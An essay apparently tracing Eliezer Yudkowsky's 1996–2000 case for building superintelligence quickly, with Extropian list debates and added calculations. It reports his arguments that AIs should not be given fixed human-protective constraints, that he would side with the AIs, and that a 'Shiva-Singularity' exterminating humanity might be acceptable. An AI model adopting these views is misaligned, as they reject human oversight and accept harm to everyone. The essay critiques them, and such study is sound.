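# Eliezer Yudkowsky's early case for hastening the Singularity (1996–2000)

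## The 1996 essay, its readers and its forecast of runaway growth

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer on artificial intelligence and the best-known advocate of halting the development of AI more capable than humans. Between 1996 and 2000 he held the opposite view, that humanity should build a smarter-than-human mind as fast as it could. He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence through technology and the change that follows from it. He argued that an intelligence able to improve itself would do so quickly, that a smarter mind would choose better than humans can, and that it had to arrive before weapons made with molecular nanotechnology destroyed humanity. The argument about rapid growth came first, in "Staring into the Singularity", an essay he put on the web at seventeen.

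Yudkowsky had no academic position or degree, and Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* describes him as an autodidact who never attended college. His audience was the Extropians, a 1990s movement that favoured radical human enhancement and unhindered technology and argued about both on an influential mailing list. The list's readers were familiar with molecular nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to build objects atom by atom with programmable machines of molecular size. Nobody had built such a machine in 1996, but the technology would make possible very fast computers and, in the wrong hands, very destructive weapons.

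The idea of the Singularity came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence, whether through computers, networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected runaway progress to follow, because a smarter mind could make a still smarter one in less time. The statistician I. J. Good had called this an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Vinge also thought that forecasting would fail at that point, since a human author cannot work out what smarter minds will do. He thought the quality of a mind's thinking mattered more than its speed, because a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

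In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled finding Vinge's idea in a library copy of the collection *True Names*. He immediately thought that Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." His own essay followed within months, and by 1998 he thought large parts of it were wrong.

### The texts and their dates

Yudkowsky announced "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians on 18 November 1996, in a message titled *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. *Singularity Analysis* (1998) answered critics with what he called educated guesses. *The Plan to Singularity*, dated 1 January 2000, set out a programme for building a "seed AI", an AI that starts below human level and repeatedly redesigns itself to become smarter. *The Singularitarian Principles*, dated the same day, defined a Singularitarian as someone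 who thinks the Singularity desirable and works to bring it about. From 2000 he also ran a mailing list, SL4, named after the highest level on his scale of how startling ideas about the future are.

Most copies now in circulation are revisions. The usual text of the 1996 essay is *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, dated 27 May 2001. Yudkowsky revised the *Principles* on 19 April 2001 and the *Plan* six days later. The revised *Principles* includes remarks on "Friendly AI", his later term for AI deliberately designed to be benevolent. On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on the *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* could find no copy of "Staring" older than one updated in 2000. The Extropians archive is better evidence for the 1990s because its messages are dated and Yudkowsky's critics quoted him at length.

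### Four years to infinity

The essay begins with Moore's Law, the trend of computing speed doubling about every two years. Since each doubling comes from engineers' work, Yudkowsky restated the trend as one doubling per two years of *work*. He then supposed that computers as capable as humans do this work. Once their speed has doubled, they do two years of thinking in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes one year. The following doublings take six months, three months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... never total more than four years, and within those four years the number of doublings has no limit.

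This reasoning goes back to 1996. In a reply on the list hours before the essay was announced, Michael Lorrey (1996) quoted a message in which Yudkowsky wrote that computer power would go to infinity "four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". Lorrey objected only that the real doubling time was eighteen months, which would shorten the total to three years.

The essay's famous date is 2021. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, by the blogger Laurel Papworth (2005), reproduces an opening that calculates this date from then-current computing speeds, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power. It is the date at which the hardware matches the brain, though readers can easily take it for the date of the Singularity. The four-year series starts then, and would end in 2025 if software of human ability were ready as soon as the hardware was. Yudkowsky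 added that he would like to do it sooner. An earlier version of the essay gave a later date. *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), quotes a copy that put human-equivalent computers at around 2035. In July 2001 Yudkowsky reposted his letter from the March 2000 issue of *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine, in which he called the 2035 estimate obsolete in both its hardware trend and its figure for the brain.

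A date derived this way is only as reliable as the estimate of the brain's computing power. Vinge reported that some participants at a 1992 workshop thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others thought the gap might be as much as ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, those two estimates give dates about 46 years apart.

### How much diminishing returns the argument can bear

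Yudkowsky's series holds only if every doubling takes the same amount of research. As an added check that is not his own, suppose each doubling takes *k* times as much research as the last. The researchers think twice as fast after each doubling, so each interval is *k*/2 times the previous one, and for any *k* below 2 the intervals sum to 2/(1 − *k*/2) years.

| *k* | Successive doublings, in years | Time until speed goes to infinity |
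|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Never: steady exponential growth |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.13, 3.91 | Never: growth slows down |

So the runaway survives a good deal of diminishing returns, but the timetable does not.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reached the same boundary with calculus. He let *W* stand for the world's knowledge and *V* for computer speed, and assumed that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. If each equal addition to knowledge multiplies speed by a constant factor, speed becomes infinite at a definite time, as in Yudkowsky's case with *k* = 1. Moravec called that assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Under weaker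 assumptions speed still became infinite, until he let it grow only in proportion to knowledge (*V* = *W*), which gave ordinary exponential growth, as in the row for *k* = 2. He could not settle the cases between *V* = *W* and *V* = *W*², but the series shows that speed still becomes infinite if it grows as any power of knowledge above the first, because *k* is then below 2.

Hanson had already raised the question of *k*'s actual value on the Extropians list. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge, of whom thirteen did, and then opened the debate to the Extropians for two weeks in September 1998. He called Yudkowsky's passage the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, but objected that doubling times had not shortened over half a century in proportion to the number of people doing hardware research.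 If more and more researchers are needed to keep the same pace, each doubling takes more work than the last, and *k* is above 1. This counts against the idea that every doubling takes equal effort, but it would prevent runaway growth only if the research workforce had itself doubled every time speed did. Hanson had no figures for this and asked the list for them.

Damien Sullivan (1998), in the same thread, made what seems the more awkward point for Yudkowsky. Sullivan argued that chip designers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, so they were not the essay's "unenhanced minds". The feedback loop had been running for years and had produced exponential growth, and he saw no reason why the next step should be explosive. Moravec's equations suggest a possible answer. In the version Moravec thought most realistic, humans contribute at a steady pace and computers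 add a growing share. Progress then looks like Moore's Law while the human share dominates, and grows faster afterwards. The smooth record up to 1998 is therefore consistent with both views.

Yudkowsky (1998) replied to Hanson within three hours and gave up the scenario as a forecast, having meant it as an illustration of positive feedback. Nothing justified continuing the doublings forever, he wrote, or assuming that AIs would have the same abilities and doubling time as human engineers. He still defended the scenario as a lower bound, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. Hanson answered that it might be greatly optimistic in other respects, and would have to survive criticism on those points before anyone could treat it as a lower bound. Hanson was right, because an estimate that leaves out helpful factors is cautious only if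 it doesn't also leave out obstacles.

By then Yudkowsky's confidence rested instead on his belief in his own ability, which Hanson could hardly test by looking at trends in chips. In the same reply he wrote that with computing power equal to a brain's, and a Manhattan Project to help him, he thought he could have an AI of transhuman scientific ability running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He believed it would happen "Because I, personally, think I can do it."

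### Bottlenecks other than thinking speed

Faster thinking does not make a factory run faster. Suppose (again an added calculation) that of the two years behind each doubling, eighteen months go on thinking and six on building and testing the new chips, and that only the thinking speeds up. The intervals are then 2 years, 1.25, 0.88, 0.69 and so on, settling towards six months. Their sum has no limit, so speed would never become infinite. It would still grow a millionfold in about thirteen years, compared with forty at the old pace, which would be an enormous change. Commerce adds another delay, since, as Lorrey pointed out, manufacturers release products when falling costs make them profitable and lose money if they release them earlier. Vinge had considered a more complete failure, in which nobody learns to automate design and hardware performance levels off.

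*Singularity Analysis* focuses on bottlenecks. Yudkowsky described a seed AI by three quantities: its computing power, the efficiency of its code, and the intelligence that results from the two. As the AI becomes more intelligent it can improve its code, which raises its intelligence again, and this cycle either sustains itself or dies away. The available hardware is fixed for a while, so progress depends on how much efficiency the AI gains from each increase in intelligence. If it gains too little, it gets stuck. Yudkowsky guessed that this would happen below human level, when the AI could tune its own programs but did not yet understand their overall design, and that it would then shoot past human ability in a "sharp snap upwards".

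Max More, a leading Extropian, expected human-level AI but saw no reason why it should immediately become drastically superhuman. Yudkowsky considered this the best objection he had met, and strengthened it by adding that all humans operate at much the same level of intelligence, which might mark a barrier that any mind runs into. He answered that people do not rewire their own brains. A genetically directed process wires them, and that process does not improve when the person gets smarter, so the human plateau is weak evidence about a mind that can rewrite itself. This seems a good reply to the evidence from human brains, though it gives no positive reason to expect the sudden jump. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the return on self-improvement that the jump depends on, and repeated that More could be right.

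In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue and noted that hardly anyone had treated Good's thesis formally. The announcement, *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, presents as open three questions whose answers the 1996 series had assumed: what an investment in cognition yields, whether a mind can reinvest the yield in making itself smarter, and whether the process then dies out or grows explosively. It expresses the hope that economists will take them up.

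### Hard for whom?

Yudkowsky also made a claim in the essay that does not depend on infinities, which is that a problem is hard only relative to a mind's level of intelligence. He held that a slightly higher level would make some impossible problems obvious, and that a high enough level would make all of them obvious.

His clearest illustration, in *Singularity Analysis*, compares programming with picturing a solid object. People can rotate an object in their heads because they have a visual cortex, a part of the brain specialised for sight. Without one, they would have to work through the geometry step by step, which is roughly how they write software, since they have no brain region for code. An AI with a "codic cortex" would perceive a program as directly as people perceive a shape, and would easily see most errors. He thought such an advantage could also outweigh experience, so that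 six billion people who know a trillion words between them might still lose to a mind that has heard a hundred words and worked out the concept of a letter.

In November 1996 Yudkowsky had posted a cruder version of the argument to the list, claiming that recursive Moore's Law would eventually handle any task, however steeply its difficulty scaled, without any increase in intelligence. This is true only if computing power goes to infinity. If it grows only exponentially, and each added item doubles the computation a task requires, then each doubling of speed allows just one more item.

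The claim about smarter minds is much more plausible for problems that need a new idea than for those that need new facts, because a drug trial may take years whoever designs it. The claim is false for some problems in mathematics. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Yudkowsky's claim was therefore too strong in covering "all" problems, though his practical conclusion could still hold if the claim were true of most.

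On this argument, if a problem's difficulty depends on the solver, a year spent making a better solver may do more against disease, poverty or any other problem than a year spent on the problem itself. Every cause then becomes a reason to work on the same project. Yudkowsky had already turned this into an instruction when he announced the essay, calling "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" the "Interim Meaning Of Life".

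## Why a smarter mind was expected to do good

A mind that can solve almost any problem might still solve the wrong ones, or solve them at humanity's expense. To make speed the "Interim Meaning Of Life", Yudkowsky also had to argue that a smarter mind would choose well. He did so in messages to the Extropians between 1996 and 1998 and in longer texts over the next two years. The argument has four steps, though he did not number them:

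1. Humans do not know what ultimately matters. In early December 1998 Yudkowsky (1998) told the list, "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you."
2. If anything does matter, a smarter mind is likelier to find out what. In the same message he wrote that he saw no way of working it out without superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human.
3. A mind that finds out will act on it. On 3 December 1996 Yudkowsky assured the list that "the Powers will be ethical", a Power being a superintelligent being.
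4. So the best thing to do in the meantime is to create that mind. Yudkowsky published this conclusion first, in the announcement of 18 November 1996, and gave his reasons over the following weeks.

Yudkowsky described a mind as a system of goals, most of which serve other goals. A person crosses the room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to stop an itch, and dislikes the itch because evolution made it unpleasant. The chain stops there, at a goal that evolution installed without any justification. Something that ultimately matters, or the Meaning of Life, would be a goal that justifies itself and so gives the chain a proper end. He compared it to the First Cause, which needs no earlier cause, and inferred that it would be the same for every observer.

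Eleven days later Yudkowsky asked what a perfect reasoner would do if it gave no goal any value in advance. He thought it would arrive by itself at the goal of finding out what the Meaning of Life is. Whatever the ultimate goal turns out to be, finding it is a step towards reaching it. The search is an "interim" goal because it lasts only until it succeeds. But a reasoner that values nothing has no reason to begin the search. Yudkowsky avoided this problem by assuming that some goal has positive value, and two years later he argued for acting on that assumption.

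### The wager

In December 1998 a list member, Alejandro Dubrovsky, asked for the chain of logic that led him to seek the Singularity. Yudkowsky began with two possibilities: either every goal has zero value, or at least one does not. Let *p* be the probability that at least one does, and *V* the value of some action in that case. (He called the probability "Unknown"; the symbols are added here.) The expected value of the action is then

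*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *V*

Yudkowsky argued that the probability *p* that anything matters does not affect which action is best. If one action would have twice the value *V* of another if something does matter, it has twice the expected value whether *p* is 0.9 or 0.001. One may therefore act as if something matters, though he added that this does not prove that anything does. He then argued that superintelligence was the means of reaching this unknown goal. That step relied on two claims about the physical world that he thought very probable but too complex to justify in the message.

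In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky gave a moderate probability to a superintelligence becoming certain that all goals are worthless and falling idle. He didn't worry about this because he thought the possibility cancels out of any decision. This reasoning is best known from his *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which readers call the "TMOL FAQ" and which he updated in 2000. He opened it by declaring that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors", and later said that an AI with no initial goals could reason its way to one.

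The two possibilities leave out a third, in which things matter to people although no single answer holds for every mind. Yudkowsky addressed this separately, writing that if morality has no observer-independent answers, nobody can truly show that he is wrong to do what he wants, and he wants to act as if there are such answers. That justifies his own conduct, but it doesn't help someone who wants something else, such as to stay alive. Damien Sullivan had already raised the difficulty in 1996, when he asked who was doing the valuing and observed that, to him, the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him. Yudkowsky replied that if human lives had no objective meaning then, ethically speaking, he didn't mind if the Powers ground people up for spare atoms, and Sullivan answered that he did care.

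A larger gap is that the wager cancels only the case in which nothing matters. If something does matter, and the machine finds out what it is but pursues something else, the result may be very bad, and that does not cancel. Suppose success is worth 100 and this kind of failure −100. Building the machine is then worthwhile only if success is more likely than this failure. The wager does not establish how likely either is, so the argument depends on the third premise.

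### Deferring to intelligence

Yudkowsky argued most fully for the first two premises in the principle called "Intelligence" in *The Singularitarian Principles*. He asked whether an ape could have understood a Neanderthal, or Socrates predicted the 1800s. He wrote that anyone who offers a complex philosophical argument today admits that virtually everyone who lived before its invention would have got the question wrong. He saw no reason to think that this process had ended with him. He believed that at least as many fundamental arguments remained to be discovered as he had already found, and that without the last five years' learning he would "get everything wrong". If humanity is too young to know how to choose, he argued, it can only defer to intelligence itself. He called this the ultimate reason he was a Singularitarian.

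The main idea goes back at least to 4 December 1998, when Yudkowsky wrote that he feared human morality was wrong as well as arbitrary, and compared trust in it to the belief, 500 years earlier, that the Earth was flat. (Educated Europeans of 1500 knew that it was round, but the comparison doesn't depend on the example.)

This is a good argument for humility but a weaker one for deference. We can say that earlier thinkers were wrong about morality, rather than just different from us, only if we already know something about the right answer. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at the London School of Economics, made a similar objection. He wrote that everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that together they could name many such truths.

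Yudkowsky would not say that he *knew* this, but he put the probability that such torture was "not right" at 90% or more, and said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He also refused to grossly violate ordinary morality to reach the Singularity, because he thought the ends could not justify the means for any being short of superintelligence. So he let probable moral beliefs govern how he would pursue the project, and it is hard to see why he should give them so little weight in deciding what to build.

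The list member Paul Hughes raised another objection to Yudkowsky's distrust of human goals. Yudkowsky had called the survival instinct a set of genetic puppet strings and wanted a goal derived by pure logic instead. Hughes (1998) replied in *Singularity of another kind* that evolution had also produced the brains that do the logic, so the derived goal was just as arbitrary. Engineers can test their reasoning despite this origin, since a bridge falls down if the reasoning behind it is bad enough. Nobody has a comparable test for a conclusion about what ultimately matters, so Hughes's objection seriously weakens Yudkowsky's case for a goal derived by logic.

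### Right without being kind

Even if a superintelligence did what was right, people might not like the result. In 1996 Yudkowsky did not distinguish between what was right and what was good for people, and promised that the Powers would be ethical and "won't knock us off". By 1998 he had separated the two. In *Singularity Analysis*, he admitted that when he made the promise he had no idea what "ethical" meant and had not realised that the ultimate good might require breaking humanity down for its atoms.

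He now thought humanity's fate depended on three questions: whether superintelligences would need the atoms for anything, whether they would consider humans valuable, and whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed the atoms and did not value humans, everyone would die. If they valued humans and left them free to choose, people could live on in a simulated world until they outgrew it. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question and said the arguments changed from month to month.

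The *Principles* went further. Yudkowsky hoped for "Apotheosis", endless growth in mind and strength for every human being, but he admitted that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people and might break them up. If they did, he wrote, perhaps they would be right, and people made intelligent enough to understand the issues would agree and commit suicide. He named the outcome in which any superintelligence exterminates humanity a "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god associated with destruction. Even if people knew this would happen, he suggested, it might still be a goal all of humanity could share, because dying in the creation of something better was less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnology war. He expected to die with everyone else in that case, and he called the prospect much less attractive than Apotheosis.

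These passages come from the copy revised in April 2001, so their wording may be later than January 2000. In this version, they are more guarded than the 1996 messages. Yudkowsky recalled once being sure that superintelligent meant "super-ethical" and that this meant kindness and love. He still thought the first belief was probably true, but he now marked the second "unknown".

Yudkowsky had been willing to accept human extinction earlier. When Bostrom wrote in December 1998 that people would want to make sure superintelligences were kind to humans, Yudkowsky (1998) answered that doing so would be as immoral as torturing children to death, "but with a much higher certainty of evil". In January 1999 J. R. Molloy quoted him as saying that if things were really that bad, he would side with the AIs. Yudkowsky made an exception for an insane AI, which he thought might be randomly destructive and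 would have nothing in common with people.

A Shiva-Singularity is consoling only if humanity's successor is "something better". If the successor kills everyone and then spends the galaxy's resources on a worthless aim, the deaths are as pointless as those in a war. So this argument also assumes that the superintelligence will act on what is right.

### The charge of worship

Some Extropians thought he was taking all this on faith. In December 1996 the list member Anders Sandberg complained of "singularity-worship". In a passage quoted in *Singularity-worship* (Forste, 1996), Sandberg wrote that the Singularity had no more real support than the inevitability of the dictatorship of the proletariat, and asked for a well-researched paper. Eric Watt Forste agreed, pretended to confuse the Singularity with the Rapture, and pointed out that even people who agreed on what the word meant disagreed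 about whether the event would be good.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that he was hardly sitting idle, and that some problems were "post-Singularity", including whether the Singularity was a good thing and whether the Powers would be ethical. He thought such problems needed answers only so far as they affected present action, and that "Almost certainly" and "of course" were good enough for that purpose. But these two answers affect present action more than any others could, since they decide whether anyone should try to bring about the Singularity.

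When pressed for his reasons, Yudkowsky wrote that a mind that questions all its goals will form the idea of an ultimate goal and look for it, and that what it finds may override whatever its makers built in. He therefore warned that installing Laws of Robotics, the fixed rules that govern the robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction, could backfire badly.

Not everyone on the list agreed. Sandberg quoted Peter McCluskey, who found the Singularity motivating because one person might make the difference between a future of friendly beings and one of hostile beings. This assumes that the Powers' character depends on who builds them and how. By the end of the month, Yudkowsky had admitted, in a passage quoted by Hara Ra, that he could not disprove the existence of Powers not bound by ethics. He said it would depend on how far a Power could redesign itself. Hara Ra remarked that replacing "Powers" with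 "God" turned the thread into theology.

He had less patience with fears of an angry machine. One correspondent, who claimed an IQ of 160 and found most of humanity irritating, could not see what would keep an AI with an IQ of 1600 from starting Armageddon just to end the annoyance. Yudkowsky (1996) answered in *SI* by quoting a clergyman who had calculated the dimensions of heaven and the height of its walls. The mockery was fair, because irritation is a human trait and nothing suggests that a machine would have it. But a machine could be dangerous without being irritated, because it might have a use for the atoms people are made of.

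### From knowing what is right to doing it

Yudkowsky's best argument for the third premise is in *Singularity Analysis*. A seed AI's goals have to survive every redesign. Yudkowsky reasoned that everything else the AI knows would support a goal with good reasons behind it, but nothing would restore an arbitrary goal that lapsed at even one stage. He gave an 85% chance that, at least in an AI humans could design, there was a point beyond which the rational goals were certain to prevail. Even without such a point, he thought they were nearly certain to prevail in practice. As evidence, he cited the long tradition of slightly more intelligent people replacing evolution's goals with their own.

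Bostrom thought this confused recognising good with caring about it. In the message that Yudkowsky answered on 6 December 1998, Bostrom agreed that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise good and bad, but he pointed out that some very intelligent humans were very wicked. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival.

Yudkowsky called building fixed constraints into an AI exactly the wrong answer. Designers might get the values wrong, he wrote, and an intelligence that kept improving itself could magnify the error. A rigid definition of "human" might condemn people to live for ever, forbidden to change and unable even to relieve their boredom. He gave a 1% chance that such constraints could bring about a paradise where the alternative was extermination. He wanted to program the AI to look for correct answers instead of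 giving it a particular set of answers.

Bostrom (1998) replied that a superintelligence could work out what people had meant by their moral terms, and that designers could add safeguards, such as letting humans or their descendants democratically overrule the other laws. He also argued for sparing humans as a kind of insurance, since the universe had room for a few inefficient humans and sparing them would take few resources, while destroying them would be a moral catastrophe if their lives turned out to matter. He thought people should protect themselves even if doing so was slightly immoral. The next day he added that he did not mean coercion, since superintelligences with well-chosen values would not want to hurt anyone.

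Yudkowsky was right that a small mistake in specifying values might have terrible results. But his alternative has the same weakness, because someone must decide what the AI will count as a correct answer to a moral question and make it care about the answer.

In 2012 Bostrom generalized his side of the dispute as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a machine whose only aim is to win at chess could master moral philosophy. It could then predict what people will praise and condemn, which might help it win. But if it considered replacing its aim with a nobler one, it would judge the change by its current aim and see that it would win fewer games. Such a machine would also take care not to lose its goal, which answers most of the argument about redesigns. A programming error could still erase the goal, and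 Yudkowsky could say that only a goal supported by reasons would then return. But it would return only in a mind that is moved by the reasons it discovers, and whether a smarter mind would be is what the two sides dispute.

*General purpose intelligence*, a forum essay defending the thesis, excludes goals too complex to be feasible and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as a wish to be stupid. The remaining claim is that highly intelligent agents with almost any other goal *can* exist. This contradicts the view that every superintelligence must be moral, but it does not contradict Yudkowsky's 85%, which was an estimate of what would happen to the AIs that people could actually design. It does mean that he needed evidence about those AIs and could not rely on the nature of intelligence.

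The philosopher David Chalmers, in his 2010 analysis of the Singularity, connected the disagreement with David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that reason works out how to get what one wants but does not settle what to want, while Kant held that moral requirements follow from reason itself, so a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, a superintelligence that understood ethics and ignored it would be making a mistake, but it might still be better than any human at physics, persuasion and war. To support the third premise, a Kantian would have to show that a mind cannot become that good at prediction and planning without also becoming rational in the moral sense. Bostrom's examples of clever and wicked humans suggest that it can.

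Another defence is that nobody can write out a complex final goal by hand, so a superintelligence would have to learn its goals, which means reasoning about them. This makes it less plausible that a brilliant machine would be stuck with a stupid aim. But learning needs a standard of success, which the designers supply whether they mean to or not. If the standard comes from human examples and judgements, the machine may well turn out decent, but only because its designers made the kind of choice Bostrom was asking for. Yudkowsky later took this side, and argued in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that whether an argument compels a mind depends on how the mind is made.

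In 1998 Bostrom wrote that if postponing the Singularity by a year would greatly improve everyone's chance of surviving it, the right thing to do was to wait. Yudkowsky answered that if human survival was the moral aim, the superintelligences would see that. If they were not bound by morality, there would be "a REAL problem", but he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it". He did not morally care when the Singularity came, as long as it came within the next thousand years or so. He was in a hurry because he thought that the longer it took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first.

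## Why it had to arrive before nanotechnology

Yudkowsky feared molecular nanotechnology, whose machines could build weapons and copies of themselves. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he wrote that he expected such weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened. He wanted at least one smarter-than-human mind to exist by then, with enough power to prevent this. Much of the argument is in an appendix on "navigation", his name for the skill of choosing between possible futures.

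### Why he expected a war

Yudkowsky was more afraid of a "nanowar", fought with weapons people had built on purpose, than of "grey goo". Writers on nanotechnology often discussed grey goo, an accident in which self-copying machines escape and consume everything living. In September 1997 a member of the Extropians list suggested that widespread nanotechnology would be safe, because billions of people who wanted to live would be working on defences against the one who wanted to kill. Yudkowsky replied that the killer would win, partly because a defence is much more complicated to develop than an attack. He also expected the killers to be governments, which would fall back on mutual assured destruction, in which each side holds off because the other could still destroy it in return. But he thought that none would trust the others, that any work on defences might provoke a first strike, and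 that the result would be "a very short war".

In March 2000 the list member Zero Powers asked why mutual assured destruction, which had prevented a nuclear war, would not also work with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had argued in January 1999 that nanotechnology would be far more destructive than nuclear weapons, that a country could develop it with less visible warning, that it would be better suited to a first strike, and that whoever used it would gain more. The point about first strikes matters most, because deterrence fails if an attacker can disable the other side's weapons before that side can fire them.

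He had seen only one "halfway sane" analysis, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler founded. Gubrud argued that roughly equal rivals would each feel pressure to start a military build-up first, and that new forms of attack would make older weapons, including nuclear ones, vulnerable. A nuclear power that saw a rival getting close to this capability might therefore use its missiles while they still worked.

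In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (August 1999) guessed how long several applications would take once nanotechnology existed. He gave three months for military goo, six months for spaceships, a year for shields against accidental goo and two years for a working colony on the Moon. He thought there would never be a shield against military goo. On this timetable nobody would escape, because military goo would arrive 21 months before the colony.

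Yudkowsky's claim that attack would be easier than defence was plausible. He later recalled being surprised that other enthusiasts expected defence to be easy when, he said, people could not even secure computer networks. Even Billy Brown, a list member who had teased him for his pessimism, agreed that military nanotechnology had "huge destructive potential".

The step from there to human extinction is weaker. Yudkowsky admitted in the *Plan* that he found the descent into chaos hard to visualise, and that he could not find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long the software for each would take. In the August message he had expected either a nanowar or a dictatorship, and a dictatorship would leave people alive. He had also assumed that almost everything would arrive at once. By July 2000 he thought it more likely that nanomaterials would start at thousands or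 millions of dollars a gram and get ten times cheaper every year or so. By this report's calculation, a material would then take about six years to fall from $1,000 a gram to a dollar a kilogram, or about nine years from $1 million a gram. Governments would have had years of warning, though they might have used that time to arm.

### From dates to a deadline

To find out which technology would come first, Yudkowsky used "CRNS time", for "Current Rate No Singularity". A CRNS date is when a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies on the list came first. The *Plan* gives these estimates, from which the last column follows:

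| Technology | CRNS date | Years after nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier | 0 |
| Adults with brains altered for greater rationality | 2015 | 5 |
| AI | 2020 | 10 |
| Devices that join a brain to a computer | 2020 | 10 |
| Contributions from people with brains altered in childhood | 2030 | 20 |
| Uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) | 2040 | 30 |

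AI was thus due about ten years too late. But Yudkowsky thought it was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, whereas uploading was due thirty years too late and needed a huge laboratory. He therefore set a target of 2010 for AI, and preferably 2005. *SITE*, the message that announced the *Plan*, also gave 2010, "assuming we get started soon" (Yudkowsky, 2000), so the target was not a later revision.

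The preference for 2005 makes sense given the uncertainty about when nanotechnology would arrive. Yudkowsky started from Drexler's prediction of 2015 and adjusted it for other experts' guesses and recent news. He arrived at a 95% chance that nanotechnology would come between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance that it would come between 2007 and 2015, with a midpoint of 2012. Reports of breakthroughs and large investments then led him to move the midpoint to 2010 or earlier. If the whole curve is moved two years earlier and the probability outside each range is split evenly between early and late arrival (he did neither himself), an AI finished in 2010 has a 50% chance of arriving before nanotechnology, and one finished in 2005 has a chance of about 82%.

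Some of the dates had little evidence behind them. In August 1999 den Otter, a list member who preferred uploading to AI, checked Yudkowsky's cited source for the 2040 date, an article by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, and could not find the date in it. Yudkowsky conceded this and added that the article was about mapping the brain's wiring, which is not the same as uploading. He still seemed to remember an estimate of 2040 from somewhere, and the *Plan* included the date five months later.

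Den Otter also pointed out that if nanotechnology came in 2015, uploading could follow by 2020. Yudkowsky more or less agreed on the timing, since he expected uploading four years after nanotechnology, but he did not expect anyone to be alive to use it.

### A choice between two actions

The *Plan* illustrates navigation with a choice between two actions. A1 has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to a Singularity, while for A2 the chances are 20% and 45%. To choose, one multiplies the value of each future by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the higher total. Yudkowsky gave the futures no values, so the example doesn't determine which action is better. He wrote that he had never used the arithmetic, and that getting the relative quantities right to within an order of magnitude was enough for clear advice.

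The example is easy to complete. Count a Singularity as +1, nanowar as −*N* and everything else as 0:

A1 = 0.50 − 0.30*N*

A2 = 0.45 − 0.20*N*

A1 is better only if *N* is below 0.5, meaning nanowar is less than half as bad as a Singularity is good. If nanowar is as bad as a Singularity is good, A1 scores 0.20 and A2 scores 0.25. Since Yudkowsky's first rule of navigation was "Don't toast the planet", he would presumably have chosen A2, even though it makes a Singularity less likely. In the actual race he saw no such conflict, because he thought faster AI work would make a Singularity more likely and nanowar less likely.

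The more serious problem is that the example treats every Singularity as equally good. Suppose that A1 is the hasty option, and that only a good Singularity counts as 1 while everything else, including a bad one, counts as 0. If 60% of Singularities go well after haste and 70% go well after more care, then

A1 = 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.30

A2 = 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315

and care wins. A 50% chance of a Singularity beats a 45% chance only if haste reduces the share that goes well by less than a tenth. Someone who is unsure whether a rushed AI would be safe could easily expect a bigger reduction than that.

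Yudkowsky left this out deliberately. He wrote that humanity could not afford to be "picky, at all," about the kind of Singularity it got, and since he expected a superintelligence to do good however it came about, he had little reason to think that care would improve the result. He warned people who believed uploaded humans would be nicer than AIs against sabotaging AI research, because it would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely. This is a good argument against sabotage, but AI researchers could also improve the odds by working more carefully on their own project.

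### Whether waiting would help

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky gave reasons for haste that do not depend on the CRNS dates. He wrote that someone will sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people can choose only which comes first. A superintelligence, he argued, can at least have a conscience. Delay would leave the next generation with the same choice, and the coercion needed to enforce the delay would push research into secret projects, probably run by rogue states or terrorists. He also cited the 150,000 people who die every day, and he wanted his four grandparents, who were all still living, to stay alive.

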